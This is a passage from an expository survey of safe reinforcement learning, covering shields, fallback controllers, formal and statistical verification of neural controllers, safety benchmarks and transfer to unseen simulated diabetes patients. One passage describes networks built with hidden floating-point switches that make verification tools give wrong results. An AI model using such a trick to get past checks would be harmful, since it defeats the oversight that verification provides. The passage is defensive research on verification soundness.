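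When the designers merge states instead, they can sometimes bound the error. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) covers a continuous state space with a lattice of points and lets each point stand for its neighbourhood. To avoid overestimating safety, it subtracts a penalty at every step from the estimated probability of staying safe. The penalty is the number of features in the model, times a constant for how fast the features change, times the spacing of the lattice. With ten features, a constant of 1 and a spacing of 0.001, the penalty is 0.01 per step, so a guarantee over ten steps cannot exceed 90%. That spacing requires about 10¹⁵ points for five variables that each range from 0 to 1. A coarser lattice needs fewer points but increases the penalty, which lowers the probability of safety that can be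 guaranteed.

**Interval MDPs** replace each transition probability with a range, and the calculation assumes the worst value in every range. They are a simple case of the rectangular uncertainty sets in the previous section. The ranges can cover both statistical error and the differences between states that the abstraction has merged. The guarantee holds only if the true probabilities lie within the ranges, and wide ranges can leave the agent with no permitted action. If the designers of the icy grid had allowed for a backward slide with probability between 0 and 10%, no tile would be permanently safe, and a zero-threshold shield would have no action to allow anywhere.

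**Learned dynamics** remove the need to write down the transitions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) uses Gaussian processes, which are statistical models that predict the next state with a margin of uncertainty. The margin is usually narrow near past data and wide elsewhere, so the shield is more cautious in unfamiliar territory. The proof assumes smooth dynamics, disturbances with a known bound, and margins that contain the true value as often as they should. The last assumption failed early in training, and some runs were unsafe before the agent had collected enough data for accurate margins. By the end of training, there were no unsafe runs in any of the ten simulated tasks. A deployed machine would have had accidents in that early period unless the data came from somewhere else.

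**Data-driven invariant set** methods estimate the safe region itself from recorded transitions. Hashimoto and colleagues look for a set of states from each of which some policy can stay inside the set for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. They assume that the transition probabilities are weighted sums of known features, which they describe as a compromise for tractability rather than a claim about how physical machines behave. They estimate the unknown weights from data and subtract a margin for statistical error. The margin does not cover effects that the features miss, such as that of a worn bearing.

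Their method also needs an initial safe set and fresh, independent data to certify each enlarged set, because data that helped to choose a set are likely to make it look safer than it is. Per-action permissions have the same weakness here as on the grid. Hashimoto and colleagues warn that their safe actions for different steps cannot be combined freely, because each is safe only if suitable actions follow it.

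### Falling back on a trusted controller

The Simplex architecture pairs the learned policy with a simple, trusted controller, so designers don't have to list the safe actions in every state. A monitor checks whether the trusted controller could still keep the system safe from the state it is about to enter. If it could, the learned policy stays in control. Otherwise, the trusted controller takes over.

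Goodall's shield is a recent version. The trusted controller is a simple linear one that pushes the system towards a resting point, such as a pole balanced upright. Around this point is an invariant set, a region that the system never leaves while the trusted controller is in charge, whatever the disturbances within their known bound. At each step, the monitor does the following:

1. It takes the action that the learned policy proposes and predicts the next state.
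2. It predicts the states after that, up to a fixed number of steps, with the trusted controller driving. Each prediction is a region that should contain the true state with high probability.
3. If all the regions avoid harm and the last one lies inside the invariant set, the learned policy's action goes ahead. Otherwise, the trusted controller acts.

If the system starts in a state from which it can return to the invariant set, and the monitor allows only actions after which it has confirmed the system can still return, then by induction the system can always return. The proof does not depend on the learned policy, which can be a neural network of any size and can be badly trained. Developers can also replace the policy without redoing the proof. This is an advantage over constrained learning, where any guarantee applies only to a particular policy or training procedure.

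Goodall's proof also allows a small probability of error at each step and adds these probabilities over the run. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the tolerance was 0.0001 per step and a run had 1,000 steps, so each run was guaranteed to be safe with at least 90% probability. No failures occurred in the reported evaluation.

But in Hopper the trusted controller took over at every step, so the robot collected the full reward for staying healthy while the learned policy contributed nothing. Goodall attributes this to the quality of the trusted controller and the size of its invariant set, and considers finding large enough sets for complex machines an open problem. The trusted controller came from a linear approximation of the simulator's own dynamics, so building it still required a model, even though the shield learned one of its own.

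The guarantee still holds if the learned policy is replaced, but it may fail if the environment changes. Suppose a vehicle travels at 10 metres per second and its trusted controller brakes to a stop. With a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, it stops in 6.25 metres. On ice, with a deceleration of 2, it needs 25 metres. A monitor designed for a dry road lets the learned policy drive until an obstacle is just over 6 metres away, so on ice the trusted controller takes over about 19 metres too late. The monitor also depends on its sensors, and it won't switch to the trusted controller if the camera doesn't detect the obstacle.

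### A simulated car that can always stop

The cleanest recent result of this kind comes from Oh and colleagues, who tested two monitors on Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. Depending on the task, a simulated car had to reach a goal among fixed pillars or drive quickly around a circle inside a square wall. Hitting a pillar or crossing the wall counted as a violation.

The first monitor was a neural network that estimated how safe each state was. It reduced violations compared with CPO and ordinary reinforcement learning, but did not eliminate them because its estimates contained errors. Oh and colleagues set its safety margin by trying several values and comparing the rewards and violations, which is reasonable in a simulator but a poor procedure on a road.

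The second monitor simulated each action followed by up to 100 steps of a fallback controller, and allowed the action only if the car could slow almost to a standstill without hitting anything. With this monitor, there were no violations during training on either task in any of five repetitions. The observations had 40 numbers in one task and 72 in the other, far more than the exact method could handle.

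The fallback controller was a neural network, and nobody had proved anything about it in advance. Oh and colleagues had not trained it to stop, but it had learned to slow down near obstacles or turn on the spot until they were out of view. The lack of proof did not matter, because the monitor tested the fallback again at every step. A prediction over 100 steps could guarantee safety without a time limit because a stationary car among stationary pillars stays safe indefinitely.

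The policies also earned at least as much reward as the unfiltered ones. Oh and colleagues proved that, in general, training with a perfect filter can eventually reach the same reward as the best policy that never fails. A perfect filter intervenes only if an action could take the system outside the largest region in which it can avoid failure forever. In principle, then, a shield need not permanently hold back learning, which is a common worry about shields. A filter that intervenes too often can still hold it back, as the one in Hopper did.

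The experiment did not test whether the monitor transfers to a real car. The monitor made its predictions with a simulator, and the car was also simulated, so there was no sim-to-real gap. On a real car, the monitor would need a margin for errors in its predictions of braking and steering, and it would face moving obstacles.

### Which systems have a safe state

A robot arm bolted to a factory floor can usually stop and hold its position, and a slow warehouse vehicle can stop where it is. The simulated car is a fair model of these machines if their brakes work as expected and nothing runs into them. A passenger car is a harder case because stopping is safe in a car park but dangerous in the fast lane of a motorway or on a level crossing, where the car must first get through traffic to the verge. A small drone can often land, but only if the ground below is clear.

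Other systems have no state in which they can safely stop. A walking robot that freezes in mid-stride falls over, so control barrier functions, which filter a robot's actions to slow its approach to the edge of a safe region, are more useful on a humanoid than an off switch. An insulin pump can stop delivering insulin but cannot remove what is already in the body, so a predictive shield for insulin dosing has to act well before the danger arrives. An aircraft in flight has no lasting safe state. A holding pattern is safe only until fuel runs low, and only if other traffic stays away. A collision-avoidance system such as ACAS X therefore has to find a manoeuvre that keeps two aircraft apart while both continue to fly.

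Hashimoto and colleagues object that many safe-learning methods assume a recovery controller, a reset or an emergency action, which may be unrealistic in many physical systems. Their method replaces the recovery controller with the initial safe set and the data. But if the system leaves its certified set, their algorithm stops applying the filter and ends or resets the run. This is easy in a simulator, but an aircraft that leaves its certified set in flight still needs a next action.

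## Formal verification of trained controllers

Formal verification aims to prove, before deployment, that a learned policy (usually a neural network) meets a specification for every input in a stated set, including inputs that nobody has tested. It analyzes the policy itself, whereas a shield treats the policy as a black box and checks its actions while it runs.

A formal proof may cover the network alone or the closed loop, which is the network together with the machine it controls. Researchers call both results "verified", but only a closed-loop proof can rule out a crash.

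### A proof small enough to do by hand

Suppose a small robot drives towards a wall. Its network receives the distance x to the wall in metres and outputs a speed in metres per second:

a = max(0, 2x)

b = max(0, 2x − 1)

speed = a − b

The function max(0, …), called a ReLU, is a standard building block of neural networks. This network drives the robot at 1 metre per second until it is half a metre from the wall, then reduces the speed in proportion to the remaining distance. The specification requires the speed to be between 0 and 1.5 metres per second at every distance between 0 and 1 metre.

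The simplest way to check this is interval bound propagation, which passes a range of inputs through the network one operation at a time. If x is between 0 and 1, then a is between 0 and 2 and b is between 0 and 1, so the speed is between −1 and 2. That range includes forbidden speeds, so the specification remains unproven. The calculation overestimates the true range, which is 0 to 1, because it combines a = 2, which requires a distance of 1 metre, with b = 0, which requires at most half a metre.

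Splitting the input range solves the problem:

| Distance | a | b | Computed speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 1 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 1.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 |

Every row is within the specification, so three short calculations have covered infinitely many distances. This procedure is called branch and bound. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best current tools combine it with bounds that are linear functions of the input instead of fixed numbers. These bounds keep some of the connection between a and b.

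The proof does not rule out collisions. If the robot updates its speed every 0.1 seconds, it slows down smoothly and never touches the wall. If it updates once per second, at a distance of 40 centimetres it chooses 0.8 metres per second and hits the wall half a second later, before the next update. The network is the same in both cases, and the speeds it outputs are always within the specification.

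### Following the loop through time

Reachability analysis computes, for each time step, a set that contains every state the system could be in. For the robot with 0.1-second updates, each step takes the current range of distances, computes the range of speeds and subtracts a tenth of the speed from the distance. Plain intervals give the following results for a robot that starts between 40 and 50 centimetres from the wall:

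| Step | True distance (cm) | Computed distance (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 to 50 | 40 to 50 |
| 2 | 25.6 to 32 | 21.6 to 36 |
| 4 | 16.4 to 20.5 | 8.1 to 28.8 |
| 5 | 13.1 to 16.4 | 2.3 to 27.2 |
| 6 | 10.5 to 13.1 | −3.1 to 26.7 |

The true range shrinks by a fifth at every step, while the computed range grows by a fifth. After six steps the calculation can no longer rule out a collision, although the robot is still more than 10 centimetres from the wall. The cause is the same as before. The calculation combines the shortest distance with the highest speed, but the network outputs the highest speed only at the longest distance.

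Splitting the starting range helps less here, since ten pieces extend the proof from five steps to ten. With four state variables, splitting each one's range into ten pieces would require 10,000 separate analyses.

A verification tool can therefore return one of three results. "Verified" means that the computed set stays within the specification. "Falsified" means that the tool found a specific run that violates it. "Unknown" means that the computed set was too large or the tool ran out of time. An unknown result does not indicate, even weakly, whether the controller is safe. The robot above, for example, is safe but gets an unknown result.

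Verification requires the user to supply the equations of motion, the set of starting states and the timing of the controller's updates.

### Certificates that cover all future time

A certificate replaces the step-by-step calculation with a function of the state that the user can check once. A barrier certificate is positive in every starting state and zero or negative in every unsafe state. If it is positive at one step, it is also positive at the next, so by induction the system never reaches an unsafe state.

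The robot's distance from the wall, x, is itself a barrier certificate. Within half a metre of the wall, each step multiplies the distance by 0.8, and farther away each step subtracts only 10 centimetres, so a positive distance always stays positive. The interval calculation could not show this for even six steps. The same argument works for any update period below half a second. At exactly half a second, a robot close to the wall reaches it in one step.

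A Lyapunov certificate is a function that proves a system settles at a target. The function is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and it decreases at every step. The proof usually holds only in a limited region around the target, so it does not cover a drone that a gust has blown out of that region.

For most machines, such a function is hard to find. A common approach is to train a second neural network as a candidate, then use a verification tool to check the conditions at every state in a region. This check is essential because a candidate can be wrong. VNN-COMP 2026 included 12 candidate safety certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables, and three tools settled all of them, finding six correct and six wrong.

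Another set in the same competition contained 80 questions about a Lyapunov certificate for a drone that moves in a vertical plane. Only two tools proved any of the true statements, and both settled all 80 questions. But the set's designers had replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small neural network trained to approximate them, so that the whole problem contained only ReLUs. The proofs therefore apply to an approximation of a simplified drone. Extending them even to the original equations would require a bound on the approximation error.

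### How far the tools reach on a network alone

Formal verification of trained controllers started with the networks for ACAS Xu, a version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system. Each of the 45 networks has 300 neurons, about 13,000 parameters and five inputs that describe the encounter. Each network scores five pieces of advice to the pilot, and the system picks the one with the lowest score. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues published a solver called Reluplex and used it to check ten properties of these networks. According to Ladner and colleagues, the original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

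The same problem is now easy. In 2026, the competition allowed 116 seconds for each of 186 combinations of network and property. Three tools solved every one, proving the property in 139 cases and finding a counterexample in the other 47.

In the main part of the competition, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 of 3,373 questions, or 94%. Network size is no longer a good guide to difficulty. The tool proved all 18 statements about the largest network, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, under an average time limit of 20 minutes, though some of those statements allowed only one pixel to change. It proved only 123 of 200 statements about two small vision transformers, which had about 70,000 parameters each, under a limit of 100 seconds. Transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs, and these statements allowed every pixel to change slightly.

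A tool called ACT claimed to prove all 200 transformer statements. This result may be less impressive than it looks, because the designers had filtered out almost all statements with findable counterexamples. They warn that the set would therefore rarely expose a false proof. Elsewhere in the competition, ACT received ten penalties for answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

### How far the tools reach on the closed loop

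Progress is much slower once the machine is included. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compared four tools on 12 closed-loop problems. The tools describe sets of states with polynomials and other flexible shapes, which grow much more slowly than plain intervals. Five of the problems show the range of results:

| System | State variables | Time covered | Result |
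|---|---|---|---|
| Car following another car | 6 | 5 s | all four tools verified it, each in under 4 s |
| Drone climbing to a set height | 12 | 5 s | two tools verified it, in 33 s and 58 min |
| Cart balancing a pole | 4 | 10 s | one tool verified it, for a smaller starting set |
| Spacecraft approaching another | 4 | 40 s | no tool verified it for the full starting set |
| Aeroplane | 12 | 2 s | three tools found a violation |

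The grid-based shields of the previous section could not handle twelve state variables. Reachability analysis needs no grid unless it has to split the starting set. But no controller in the competition had more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, and the longest proof for a full starting set covered 20 seconds. The problems and nearly all the answers were the same as in 2025.

Some of the proofs also depend on a narrow set of starting states. The tool JuliaReach could not verify the drone when each of six variables could start anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4. It succeeded when each range was a hundred times narrower, which reduced the volume of starting states to a trillionth of the original. The cart's controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a proof covering 10 seconds has to account for 500 passes through the network. The tool that verified the cart had first shrunk every starting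 range to 40% of its width.

The spacecraft problem has simple dynamics and a small controller, but it is hard because the speed limit depends on the distance to the other spacecraft. In one tool's analysis, the simulated runs looked stable while the computed set "explodes over time". The controller may well be safe, but nobody has proved it.

Designers can make a controller easier to verify by training it with verification in mind. Sasaki and colleagues include two controllers for a robot that must drive around an obstacle. One was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and the other was trained on whole sets of states at once so that it responds similarly to similar inputs. The tool CORA took 412 seconds to verify the ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds to verify the other.

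A closed-loop proof also holds only if its assumptions about everything outside the network hold. One of the 12 problems is a simplified collision-avoidance system related to ACAS Xu. Its networks advise a pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot can follow the advice with different accelerations. For one initial rate of descent, three tools verified that the aircraft avoid a near miss over ten seconds if the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration, but a near miss occurs if the pilot always chooses the acceleration that brings the aircraft closest together.

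Verification results also depend on assumptions about timing. Three tools verified a pendulum controller on the assumption that it updates every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool can only handle controllers that update continuously, and the same network fails under that assumption.

The equations of motion are the assumption most likely to fail on a real machine. The drone in the competition has a mass of exactly 1.4 kilograms and flies in still air. Only one of the 12 problems, a simple car, adds an error term to its equations of motion, and that error is at most 0.0001. Reachability analysis can allow for larger errors, and the guarantee transfers to the real machine if the allowed range contains the true error. But allowing for larger errors makes the computed sets grow faster, and their growth is already a problem for the tools.

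### "Verified" by sampling

Statistical model checking avoids growing sets by running the system many times in simulation and calculating how confident one can be in the result. It needs only a simulator, so it can handle far more complex machines. Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026), in *SMC-ES*, use it to produce what they call formally verified policies. Their method repeats a loop:

1. An evolutionary search makes random changes to a neural network's parameters, tries the changed versions in simulation and moves towards those that do better.
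2. A statistical test runs the resulting policy on randomly drawn scenarios. Each scenario is a starting state and a sequence of disturbances.
3. If the policy violates the specification in any scenario, that scenario goes back into the search as a case to fix. If the test finds no violation, the loop ends.

The resulting certificate bounds the probability of drawing a scenario in which the policy violates the specification to at most ε, with confidence at least 1 − δ. In the simplest test of this kind, with ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, a policy has to pass all of 4,603 random scenarios. A policy that fails more than 0.1% of the time would have less than a 1% chance of doing so.

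The best-known test case is Humanoid, a simulated two-legged robot far beyond what the closed-loop tools above can verify. Curcio and colleagues certify that their policy's failure probability is at most ε. They overstate this result when they write that the policy guarantees that the robot never falls, whatever its initial state. With ε = 0.001, a robot whose policy meets the certificate could still have a 63% chance of falling at least once in 1,000 runs.

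The test does not verify the policy in the sense used for the other tools in this section, because it covers a random sample rather than every input in a set. The sample could easily miss a rare but fatal starting state. The certificate is still useful, and is stronger evidence than the usual average over a few runs. Curcio and colleagues also tested publicly available policies trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and found that they generally failed to meet any safety guarantee.

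The certificate's probability refers to the scenarios that the simulator generates. Curcio and colleagues added artificial noise to the simulator to address the sim-to-real gap, and their method still produced certified policies. But the certificate covers real disturbances only to the extent that they resemble that noise.

### From the verified network to the running program

A correct proof about a network may not hold for the program that runs it. Verification tools usually model the network with exact real numbers, but computers store numbers with limited precision and round after every operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In double-precision arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ can give 0, because the computer cannot store 2⁵³ + 1 and rounds it down to 2⁵³. Subtracting 2⁵³ before adding 1 gives the correct answer of 1.

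Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point error can invalidate real proofs. They took a trained network that a tool had claimed would not change its answer under small changes to an input, and efficiently found inputs that broke those claims.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) argues that making verification tools account carefully for rounding is not enough, because the tools still prove statements about the ideal network. The deployed program may add numbers in a different order, depending on the hardware, the compiler and how the work is divided among processors. On parallel hardware, the order can change from one run to the next.

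To show how serious this problem could be, Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden switches that made every verification tool they tested give wrong results. A sum like the one above can act as a switch because it comes out as 0 on one computer and 1 on another. The network can then behave well in the setting the tool analyses but misclassify its inputs in the setting where it runs.

These networks were deliberately sabotaged, and an ordinary controller is unlikely to contain such a switch by accident. Rounding usually changes an output only slightly, so a proof with a comfortable margin will normally still hold. The result matters most when the network comes from a supplier the user doesn't trust. Szász and colleagues mention a promising solution, running the network in fixed-point arithmetic, where the rounding error has a known bound. Quantisation, which stores a network's weights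 with fewer bits to save memory, changes the function the network computes, so engineers need to verify the quantised version rather than the original.

The competition organisers have run into the same problem. In 2026 they began to check every claimed counterexample by running the network on a fixed version of standard software. If an input breaks the specification only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that reported it still gets full points, but a tool that claimed a proof for the same question is not penalised. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that no check can settle such borderline cases independently of the software.

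Verification tools also have ordinary bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition received at least one penalty for a wrong answer or a missing counterexample. The winning tool received one penalty, on a set of problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples. The organisers eventually want to require each tool to output a proof that a separate, much simpler program can check.

Sensors cause a larger gap than arithmetic. A proof for "every distance between 0 and 1 metre" assumes that the network receives the true distance. For a controller that uses a camera, it is hard even to specify which images the proof should cover. One set of competition problems concerns a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. Its designers attached an image generator to the controller, so that the inputs became the aircraft's position and heading plus two numbers for the surroundings. Nine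 tools settled all 60 questions. The proofs cover every image that the generator can produce from the specified ranges of inputs, but those images may not include a wet runway at dusk. Another set asks whether an indoor robot still recognises an object after its camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre.

### Whether such proofs could cover general AI

Some researchers hope to extend formal guarantees from single controllers to general AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes combining three components: a world model that describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) took up the idea in its Safeguarded AI programme.

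The proposal has the same structure as the closed-loop proofs above, which do work on small systems. Supporters can also point out that people need not verify a powerful AI system as a whole if they only use outputs that come with a proof, such as a controller for a power grid. AI could write much of the models and proofs. VNN-COMP 2026 offers some support for this. An AI coding assistant largely built the second-place tool, Vibecheck, over two months, and the tool received no penalties in the main part of the competition.

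Critics argue that nobody can produce adequate world models and specifications. Better verifiers do not resolve this objection, because they supply neither. In the competitions, people supplied both. The drone's equations of motion fit on half a page, and the spacecraft's speed limit is a single inequality. Nobody has comparable equations for how people would respond to an AI system's advice, or an inequality that defines harm to them. If the specification omits a kind of harm, as with the unmarked weak ice in the first section, the proof will still succeed.

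The supporters' best reply is that a world model can be a broad set of possibilities rather than an exact description, like the uncertainty sets in robust constrained learning. In both cases, the policy has to become more cautious as the set grows. For a factory or a power grid, engineers may be able to find a set that contains the truth and still permits useful action. But for an AI system that acts freely among people, a set broad enough to contain the truth might permit almost nothing.

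## Experiments in simulation, on fixed benchmarks and under deliberate change

The tools in the previous section can prove properties of small controllers over short periods. For anything larger, researchers mostly rely on experiments in simulation, where they train a policy, run it many times and measure the harm. They usually test in the same simulator they trained in, which shows whether a method can keep to a cost limit at all. A few studies change the simulator between training and testing, which tests transfer more directly.

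### What the benchmarks measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing methods. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), by Jan Leike and colleagues, is an early AI safety benchmark made up of small grids that illustrate safety problems. According to Ray and colleagues, the agent receives a reward, while a hidden performance function scores whether it achieved its goal safely. An agent can therefore earn a high reward and still score poorly on the performance function.

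Safety Gym, from 2019, tests whether agents can keep a known cost within a limit while doing a task. The agents receive the cost at every step, so the harm is not hidden from them. A simulated robot has to reach a goal, press the right button or push a box across a cluttered area. The robot is a simple point-like machine, a car or a four-legged walker called Doggo. Depending on the task, it must avoid hazard zones on the floor, fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. The simulator rearranges the layout at the start of every episode, so the robot cannot memorize a safe path.

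The cost is 1 on every step when the robot does something unsafe, and 0 otherwise. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps, and Ray and colleagues set the cost limit at 25, so a policy passes if it is unsafe on at most 2.5% of steps on average. They also record the cost rate over all of training, because harm during learning would matter if the robot learned in the real world.

Newer suites vary the tasks but mostly keep this way of scoring. Safety-Gymnasium (2023) includes navigation tasks and speed limits for moving robots, and SafeOR-Gym (2025) covers operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) runs the simulation on graphics processors, which makes training up to 200 times faster than on comparable older suites. One of its eight tasks uses a spider-like robot that must keep more legs off the ground at each higher level of difficulty.

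CRAX also uses a lenient cost limit of 25, so a policy that acts unsafely in every episode can still pass.

### Exceeding the limit in the training environment

Even so, standard algorithms often fail. Ray and colleagues compared several of them on Safety Gym's 18 tasks with unsafe elements. The baseline was PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used algorithm, trained here without any penalty for cost. They also tested TRPO (trust region policy optimization), an older, related algorithm, and Lagrangian versions of both, which use the adjustable penalty described in the section on constrained learning. The table gives each algorithm's reward and the amount by which its cost exceeded the limit, both as a share of PPO's.

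| Algorithm | Reward, all tasks | Excess cost, all tasks | Reward, Doggo only | Excess cost, Doggo only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (ignores cost) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CPO | 78% | 59% | 55% | 107% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 24% | 2.6% | 0% | 2.1% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 33% | 1.8% | 5% | 1.9% |

CPO exceeded the limit on nearly every task. With Doggo, it exceeded the limit by slightly more than the algorithm that ignored cost. This contradicted the original results for CPO, although Joshua Achiam was an author of both papers. Ray and colleagues attribute the failure to approximation errors and infer that their tasks are harder than the earlier ones. They also left out the learned failure predictor that had given CPO its safety margin in the original experiments, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to CPO.

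The Lagrangian methods came close to the limit but lost most of the reward. With Doggo they lost nearly all of it, even though ordinary PPO learned to walk easily. This is the same kind of safety as always choosing "up" on the icy grid, because a robot that never gets anywhere has few chances to hit things.

Newer experiments have not fully succeeded either. Tomilin and colleagues trained seven safe-learning methods for 500 million steps each, five to fifty times as long as in the 2019 experiments. No method was best across all tasks, and learning safe behaviour from camera images remained "largely unsolved". The researchers tested every policy in the environment where it was trained, so none of these failures involves a sim-to-real gap.

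### What a good score leaves out

A policy meets the limit in CRAX if its cost, averaged over 128 test episodes, is below 25. A policy that incurs no cost in 49 out of 50 episodes but spends the whole of the fiftieth in a hazard zone has an average cost of 20, so it passes. Rarer failures may not appear in the test at all. If a policy fails badly once in 1,000 episodes, there is an 88% chance that none of the 128 test episodes will contain such a failure.

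Safety Gym's cost signal also records only whether something unsafe happened, not how bad it was. Clipping the edge of a hazard zone for one step incurs the same cost as one step of contact with a gremlin at full speed. The easier version of the goal task contains a vase, and the easier version of the pushing task contains a pillar, both of which the robot can hit without incurring any cost. These simplifications are deliberate, but they mean that nothing in the cost signal teaches a policy to avoid those objects.

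Training is random, so the same algorithm can produce a good policy on one run and a bad one on the next. Researchers repeat training with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices. Ray and colleagues used three. If a method fails on a quarter of its training runs, three runs will all succeed 42% of the time, and ten will all succeed 6% of the time. Tomilin and colleagues examined how many seeds are enough. Their confidence intervals narrowed quickly up to five seeds and slowly after that, and they chose ten. Ten seeds give a reasonable estimate of average performance, but a method that fails once in 50 runs would usually show no failures in ten.

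Benchmark scores also depend on settings, such as the learning rate, that researchers choose by trying several values and keeping what works. Ray and colleagues did this by hand and warned that their results might not show any algorithm at its best. The discarded attempts hurt nobody in a simulator, but they can do harm when an engineer has to tune on the real machine. A benchmark score may therefore describe a level of safety that is available only after many unsafe tries.

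The simulated robots also get unusually good information about their surroundings. Safety Gym computes its default distance readings from the simulator's own list of objects, with a separate channel for each kind, so the robot never has to work out whether an object is a vase. CRAX's default observations also include distance readings, and the difficulty of learning from images suggests that these readings matter a lot.

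Finally, mistakes in simulation do no lasting damage. In Safety Gym, the point robot and the car trained for 10 million steps. Even a training run that stayed exactly at the limit would include 250,000 unsafe steps. After every episode, the simulator would start again with an undamaged robot and a new layout. Ray and colleagues point out that standard methods without a memory of past experience must keep having accidents to learn about them.

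### Adding real-world difficulties

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues tried to put some of the missing difficulties back. Their Real-World RL suite, published in 2020, is based on nine challenges:

1. learning on a live system from little data;
2. delays in sensors, actions or rewards;
3. large numbers of state variables and possible actions;
4. constraints that the system should rarely or never violate;
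5. hidden state, which can make a system look random or changeable;
6. several competing objectives, or a badly specified reward;
7. the need to act quickly;
8. learning from fixed logs of another controller's behaviour;
9. explaining the policy to the people who operate the system.

They built every challenge except the last into simulated tasks, such as swinging up a pole on a cart and making a humanoid walk. They then trained two leading algorithms of the time, D4PG and DMPO, for 30,000 episodes with each of five seeds. To measure how well an algorithm coped with little data, they added up the reward it lost before its performance settled and divided that by the reward the best policy earned per episode. An algorithm that earned half the best reward for 2,000 episodes and then settled would have lost 1,000 episodes' worth.

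Without the challenges, both algorithms matched published results. Their quick decline under several mild challenges at once, mentioned in the first section, may be partly due to tuning, because the algorithms kept settings known to work without the challenges.

The experiment showed that a method's excellent results on a clean benchmark were poor evidence of how it would perform on a slightly messier version of the same task. It did not test whether a trained policy transfers from one environment to another, because each agent trained on the messier version itself.

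### One simulated patient in training, nine in the test

In the most direct recent test of whether a safe policy transfers, Kwon, Lamp and Feng trained policies to manage diabetes in one simulated patient and then tried them on others (*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

People with diabetes have trouble regulating their blood glucose. Too much insulin can push it dangerously low within hours, while too little leaves it high, which does damage over time. The right dose depends on the person's metabolism, which varies widely.

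The virtual patients come from a family of physiological models that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts for simulated trials. Every five minutes, the policy receives 14 numbers, including a noisy glucose reading, the amount of insulin still active and the time of day. Its inputs do not include how sensitive the patient is to insulin or how fast they absorb food. It then recommends an insulin dose and an amount of carbohydrate to eat. Patients differ mostly in their transition probabilities, and the simulation lemma's bound on the change in a policy's performance grows with that difference.

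Kwon and colleagues used nine cohorts, one for each combination of three conditions (type 1 diabetes, type 2 with an insulin pump and type 2 without one) and three age groups. In each cohort, they trained every algorithm on patient 1 only and tested it on patients 2 to 10 with no further training. They repeated this with three seeds. Each policy trained for 5 million steps, about 48 years of treatment for a single patient.

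The main measure is time in range, the percentage of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). A second measure, the risk index, gives extra weight to dangerously high or low glucose, and lower scores are better. Kwon and colleagues treat a time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5 as examples of safe performance.

| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, unseen patients | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, unseen patients |
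|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.3 | 20.0 |

Seven of the eight algorithms met both standards on the training patient but missed both on the unseen ones. CPO's drop of 10.6 percentage points means about two and a half more hours a day outside the safe range. The eighth algorithm, PCPO, had already failed in training, and it did no worse on new patients because its performance was already poor.

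The policies did this badly even though the simulator itself rejects insulin when the glucose reading is below 70 mg/dL, requires at least an hour between doses and caps the number of doses per day. These rules applied to every policy, so the results would presumably have been worse without them.

### Whether the drop is real

Episodes were also longer in testing, lasting seven days instead of the one day used in training, so small errors could build up. This probably does not explain the drop, because Kwon and colleagues mention in an appendix that their results for the training patient also come from seven-day episodes, which would mean that both columns of the table use the same episode length. But they report no experiment that changes only the length, so it may have made a small contribution.

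Both sets of results in the paper show a drop on unseen patients, but its size is less certain. The main table gives 76.7% for CPO and 75.2% for PPO-Lagrangian, which are drops of over 10 points. The appendix gives separate results for each type of diabetes, and these average about 80.0% and 78.8%, which are drops of about 7 points. The paper does not explain the difference.

Another possible explanation is that patient 1 is easier to treat. If so, even a policy trained on patient 5 would do worse on patient 5 than the original policy did on patient 1. Training on some of the other patients would test this, but Kwon and colleagues trained only on the first patient in each cohort. PCPO's results are weak evidence against this explanation, since its policy performed very poorly but did no worse on the other patients than on patient 1. The experiment shows that the policies did not transfer,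 but it leaves open whether the methods would have worked on the other patients if trained on them.

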